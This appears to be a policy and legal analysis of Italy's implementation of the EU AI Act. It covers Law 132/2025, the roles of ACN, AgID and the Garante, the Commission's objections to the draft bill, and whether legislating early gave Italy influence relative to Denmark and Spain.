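The Omnibus creates one indirect link between AgID and the AI Office's work. Some high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The Commission is responsible for these assessments and must entrust them to notified bodies, which could include an Italian one designated by AgID. AgID would keep checking whether that body was fit for the job, but the body would work for the Commission, which can withdraw the task with immediate effect.

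The AI Office may also set up an EU sandbox for the systems it supervises. Italy's national sandbox, which must be operating by 2 August 2027, is for systems under national supervision. A developer that wanted to test an assistant built on its own model would probably apply to the AI Office.

### The code of practice and the steering group

Member states have had more opportunity to influence the rules on models than to enforce them. The main instrument is the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their duties on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. The AI Office still supervises developers that sign the code and monitors whether they keep to it, and the Commission takes their commitments into account when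 it sets a fine.

The AI Board has a sub-group on general-purpose AI, the GPAI Steering Group. Minutes published by the European Commission show that Board members, with Italy present, discussed the third draft of the code on 24 March 2025 and welcomed its progress and recent changes. At the same meeting, the AI Office's safety team briefed members on recent technical developments, and members showed a "keen interest" in working more closely on AI safety. The Office arranged an online briefing for the Board and the steering group on 3 April to present and discuss the draft code. The minutes do not show whether ACN or AgID influenced the code.

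The Omnibus has since reduced the Board's formal role. Under the original Act, the AI Office and the Board were to assess jointly whether a code covered the developers' duties. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission makes the assessment, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Italy can still help shape that opinion, but the Commission can depart from it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

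The Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, and ACN has had its detailed national powers for about six weeks. If ACN had sent a request for action on 23 October 2026, the day the decree took effect, the AI Office would have until 23 February 2027 to say whether it would act.

The public may also find it hard to follow early cases. The AI Office must publish its final decisions on the systems it supervises, including the companies' names and any penalties. The articles on requests from national authorities do not require publication, and a company under investigation has no right to see the correspondence between the Office and those authorities. A request from ACN might therefore become public only if ACN or the Office chose to announce it. The Board may learn more, because the Office must inform it when an alert from the scientific panel leads to measures against a model.

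How much the Office can do will depend on its staff. In August 2026, *L'AI Office si rafforza* (De Biase, 2026) reported a call for 40 recruits, including lawyers, software engineers, specialists in machine learning and risk evaluation, and social scientists. De Biase took the technical profiles as a sign that the Commission wanted to examine the models in depth rather than check formal compliance. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office, but these are subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so it doesn't guarantee a particular number of posts. When a provider breaks the rules on AI systems, the Office can recover the full cost of its enforcement work from that provider.

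### Cases under other Italian powers

The AI Office's exclusive powers cover only duties under the AI Act, so other Italian authorities can still act against chatbot providers under other laws. In March 2023, before the AI Act existed, the Garante used data protection law to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. OpenAI restored the service at the end of April, after changing its privacy information and age checks. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company announced an appeal. The Garante also sent the file to Ireland's data protection authority, which had become the lead supervisor because OpenAI had by then established its European headquarters in Dublin.

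## Was Italy the first member state with a comprehensive AI law, and has that given it more influence?

Italy was the first member state to pass a wide-ranging national AI law alongside the AI Act. Denmark had already named authorities and set penalties in an act passed in May 2025, and Spain had created an AI supervisory agency in 2023. The claim that Italy gained influence by legislating early is unproven. The clearest influence was the European Commission's on the Italian law. After the Commission objected to parts of the bill, the Italian Parliament rewrote or deleted several of them.

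### How Italy passed the law and what it covers

The bill reached the Senate on 20 May 2024, a day before the EU gave final approval to the AI Act. The Senate passed an amended version on 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies amended it again and approved it on 25 June by 136 votes to 94, with five abstentions, according to Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a dossier from the opposition Democratic Party, which voted against the bill. The Senate held its final vote on 17 September, according to Liguori's *New Italian legislation on artificial intelligence*. The law appeared in the Gazzetta Ufficiale on 25 September and came into force on 10 October 2025.

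Italy's law has 28 articles, against 113 in the AI Act. They set general principles, such as transparency and human oversight, and require parental consent before a child under 14 can use AI. Separate rules cover health care, employment, the professions, public administration and the courts. Most of these follow the principle that AI may assist but a person decides. Judges, for instance, must themselves interpret the law and assess the evidence. Employers must tell staff when they use AI, and professionals must tell clients.

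According to the law firm Baker Botts, the law also makes it a crime to spread AI-generated or altered images, video or voices that mislead people about their authenticity and cause unjust harm. The penalty is one to five years in prison. Using AI can also aggravate other offences. Other articles designate ACN and AgID, amend copyright law and authorise up to €1 billion of investment in AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing.

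The law is broad rather than detailed. Shortly before the bill's final reading, Giulia Agrati, a researcher at the University of Milan, found that it lacked technical and operational rules and mostly stated principles, many of them already in the AI Act (Agrati, 2025, *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*). Parliament left much of the rest to the government. Article 16 delegates rules on the data and algorithms used to train AI, and Article 24 gave the government twelve months to set out the authorities' powers. Decree 179/2026 met that deadline with three days to spare.

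### Which countries acted earlier

Italy and other member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating national authorities. Pinto (2025) found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* that some states had not formally completed their designations a week before the deadline.

Denmark's parliament adopted an act supplementing the AI Act on 8 May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. The act designates the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the court administration. It took effect on time, on 2 August 2025, according to the official text, Retsinformation's *LOV nr 467 af 14/05/2025* (2025). It lets an offender settle a case without a trial by admitting the breach and agreeing to pay a fine by a set date. Denmark therefore had national rules on fines almost fifteen months before Italy.

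The Danish act is much narrower than the Italian law. Bird & Bird, a law firm, notes that the act covers governance and penalties and makes no material change to the regulation of AI. It has no equivalent of Italy's rules for doctors and judges, or of Italy's new criminal offence. But PPC Land called the act "comprehensive" and Denmark the first state to complete national implementation. *EU AI Act Implementation Denmark Published Its National Law*, a note on AI-Regulation.com, was more cautious and placed Denmark among the first.

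Spain acted early to set up a dedicated AI agency, AESIA. Its government approved the agency's statute in August 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. Italy gave the work to two existing agencies instead. But Spain's general AI bill was still a draft when Izolda Bokszczanin-Gołaś, a political scientist at the University of Warsaw, compared national approaches. France had an AI-related law in 2023, though it covered only trials of AI video surveillance around the 2024 Olympics.

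Bokszczanin-Gołaś (2026) calls the Italian law the EU's first comprehensive national act implementing the AI Act. The article's title, *Italian Law No. 132/2025 as the First National Implementation Act*, omits "comprehensive" and is wrong, because Denmark's law came first. The article compares Italy with Poland, Germany, France and Spain, but not with Denmark.

The Italian government again claimed to be first in 2026, when ministers gave preliminary approval to two implementing decrees. *Italia steps up efforts on the AI Act*, a report by P.Sol. in the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, described them as Europe's first implementation package. The package is wider than the Danish act, with rules on dismissals, schools and police use of face recognition, but on authorities and penalties Italy was catching up with Denmark. The report also mentions observers who thought the timing risky, because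 the Digital Omnibus was about to postpone the high-risk rules that the decrees refer to.

### What "aligned to the AI Act" means in law

Il Sole 24 Ore wrote that Italy was "transposing" the AI Act, which is misleading. Member states transpose directives, which set goals that each state must turn into its own law. The AI Act is a regulation, so it does not need to be transposed.

A state may still pass measures needed to apply a regulation, such as naming an inspector. Since the *Variola* case of 1973, the EU's Court of Justice has held that a state may not copy a regulation's rules into national law in a way that hides their origin. "Aligned" means that Italy wrote its law to fit around the Act, and that courts and authorities must read it that way. It doesn't mean that Brussels has certified the law.

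The first version of the bill fitted less well. The Commission reviewed it under the TRIS procedure, set up by Directive 2015/1535. A state must send the Commission certain draft technical rules, including rules on online services, and normally wait three months before adopting them. If the Commission sees a conflict with EU law, it can issue a "detailed opinion". A state that ignores one risks infringement proceedings.

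Italy notified the bill on 2 August 2024, and the Commission replied in early November with opinion C(2024) 7814. Accounts of the opinion's scope differ. *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"* (Burelli, 2025), which relied on a Chamber record, described objections to two articles, on data centres and on labelling AI content. A report on the bill by the Senate's EU affairs committee, *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Senato della Repubblica, 2025), listed many more. Italy had probably formally notified only those two articles as technical rules, while the Commission also commented on the rest of the bill.

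| Subject | The Commission's comment | What Parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the AI Act | Refer to the Act specifically | Replaced a general reference to EU law with one to the Act |
| Definition of AI models | Use the Act's definition | Did so |
| Preference for Italian data centres in public purchasing | Clarify "critical" data and limit the rule to national security | Changed "critical" to "strategic" and made the preference optional |
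| Information for patients | Require only disclosure that AI is in use | Did so |
| Lawyers and other professionals | Remove limits on AI that is not high-risk | Softened the wording but kept AI to a supporting role |
| Courts | Align the limits with the Act | Removed the list of permitted uses and reserved decisions to judges |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Overlaps with the Act and goes further | Deleted the article |
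| Authorities | Respect the independence standard in Directive 2016/680 | Kept ACN and AgID |

The biggest concession was deleting the draft's article on labels, which would have required broadcasters to show a visible "IA" mark at the start and end of AI-generated programmes. The AI Act also requires disclosure but doesn't prescribe that mark.

The change on data centres was much smaller. Agrati argues that the law still favours centres in Italy over those elsewhere in the EU, even if it no longer requires officials to do so. In March 2025, months after the Commission's opinion, the Senate went further and required most public-sector AI systems to run on servers in Italy. The Chamber removed that requirement in June.

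### The clause against new obligations

Two clauses align the law most directly with the AI Act. Article 1(2), in the text the Chamber sent back to the Senate, requires that the law be interpreted and applied in conformity with the Act. Article 3(5) provides that the law creates no obligations beyond those in the Act for AI systems and general-purpose AI models.

Baker Botts attributes these limits to the Commission's scrutiny. That is plausible for both, but the Senate committee's list of comments includes only the reference to the AI Act. Senators added Article 3(5) in committee in March 2025, and it addresses the Commission's general concern about overlapping rules. A legal commentary, *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*, also attributes the new wording of Article 1 to a parliamentary amendment.

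Because of Article 3(5), the Milan firm that sells applicant-ranking software need not look in Law 132/2025 for a second set of technical requirements. But an Italian employer that uses the software must inform workers under the same law.

Bokszczanin-Gołaś sees a contradiction between Article 3(5) and the sector rules, some of which go beyond the Act. The two could be reconciled by reading Article 3(5) as covering requirements for the technology itself, not the duties of a doctor, lawyer or employer who uses it. The wording supports this reading, since it refers to obligations "for" systems and models. A court might still read the clause more broadly and use it to narrow the sector rules.

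Bokszczanin-Gołaś also argues that Italy gave up discretion that the AI Act leaves to member states, for example to protect workers better. The practical loss is probably small, because Law 132/2025 is an ordinary statute and Parliament can pass stricter rules later wherever EU law permits them.

Agrati had the opposite concern, doubting that such a law was needed at all and worrying that officials would apply the familiar Italian text first, even where it conflicted with the AI Act. The government maintained that the bill accompanied the Act in areas left to national law. Burelli, also at the University of Milan, thought even a corrected bill would be superfluous and that its purpose was mainly political.

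### The dispute over independence

Critics say ACN and AgID are too close to the government to be AI authorities, especially since public bodies are large users of AI. If a ministry used an unlawful AI system, ACN might have to investigate part of the government that directs it.

*Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025), by the civil society groups Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes, made the main case for a different model. The groups wanted a new independent authority to take AgID's role and the competition authority, AGCM, which is already independent of the government, to supervise the market. Three opposition senators, Basso, Nicita and Sensi, drew on these proposals in a bill for an independent authority.

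Article 70 of the AI Act requires all national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The groups read this as excluding any agency that carries out government policy. Bokszczanin-Gołaś goes further and says Article 70 requires organisational, functional and financial independence, but the article does not list these requirements. It governs how an authority uses its powers and requires adequate staff and resources, but does not specify who appoints its head.

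Article 74(8) sets stricter rules for the authorities that supervise high-risk systems in policing, migration, justice and elections. These authorities must meet the conditions in Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. They may not take instructions from anyone, and they need a transparent appointment procedure, their own staff and a separate budget.

The contrast between the two articles weakens the critics' legal argument, because EU legislators demanded a fully independent body only for the most sensitive uses. Other states have also chosen bodies within government. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government belongs to a ministry, and Spain's AESIA is attached to one. The critics' practical argument is stronger, because an agency can formally comply with Article 70 and still hesitate to confront the prime minister's office.

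In the Senate committee's summary, the Commission tied the stricter standard to the uses covered by Article 74(8), a narrower position than the groups suggested when they took its opinion as support for an independent authority across the whole field. Italy could therefore meet the objection without replacing ACN or AgID, as long as a different body supervised those uses.

The Garante had raised the issue early, arguing that the independence requirement followed from the "constitutional" dimension of the EU's AI rules, meaning their role in protecting fundamental rights (Garante Privacy, 2024). Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, told the Chamber in May 2025 that the bill still ignored its recommendations. In *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, Stanzione (2025) asked for the Garante to have a seat on the Coordination Committee, the right to see relevant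 files from ACN and AgID, and the supervisory role under Article 74(8).

The government's 2026 draft decree kept the two agencies but gave the Garante the Article 74(8) role. In its *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), the Garante supported the draft on four conditions, including the power to issue guidelines in its own field and a part in sandbox projects that use personal data. It also warned that its funding was too low for its duties, including the new ones. The compromise meets the AI Act's strictest requirement, but it leaves government agencies in charge of most other AI systems, which the civil society groups had opposed.

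### Has being early brought influence?

Italian leaders presented the law as part of a wider ambition. In March 2024 Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni said that Italy "intends to be a protagonist" in giving ethics to algorithms. Law firms later repeated that Italy was first. These statements show ambition and timing, but showing influence would take more specific evidence, such as an Italian proposal in an AI Board opinion, an important post won because of the law, or another country's bill modelled on it.

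The law gave Italy no extra formal power. Italy still has one vote on the AI Board, and its two agencies already attended before the law existed. The law also could not have helped Italy become chair while the post rotated. The first election for chair will be a better test of Italy's standing, although a candidate could win for many other reasons.

Italy may have persuaded other states in the Board or its sub-groups, but the Board's minutes don't record who said what, so they can't show whether it did.

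The national approaches that Bokszczanin-Gołaś compares do not follow the Italian model. Poland planned a new committee without detailed sector rules, and Germany chose its existing network regulator. Spain's draft added duties beyond the AI Act, whereas Italy had promised to add none. But Germany and Spain had drafts before Italy's law was final, so those drafts are weak evidence of its appeal. Bills written after October 2025 would be better evidence.

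Italy may have influenced the EU's rules on deepfakes. It made harmful deepfakes a crime in October 2025, more than a year before the EU's ban on "nudification" systems took effect. However, the Italian offence punishes the person who spreads the material, while the EU ban mainly targets the companies that offer the tools. The order of events alone doesn't show that Italy inspired the ban.

Italy's bill may have had more effect as a warning. *AI Legislation*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, treated the Commission's opinion on the bill as a message to all member states not to add their own rules where the AI Act already applies. Even that effect is uncertain, because in March 2025, four months after the Commission objected to Italy's labelling rule, Spain's government approved a draft law with its own mandatory labels for AI-generated content.

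An early law could also have given Italy practical experience to share with other authorities. The delay in the decree reduced that advantage, and Denmark's authorities have had longer to gain such experience.
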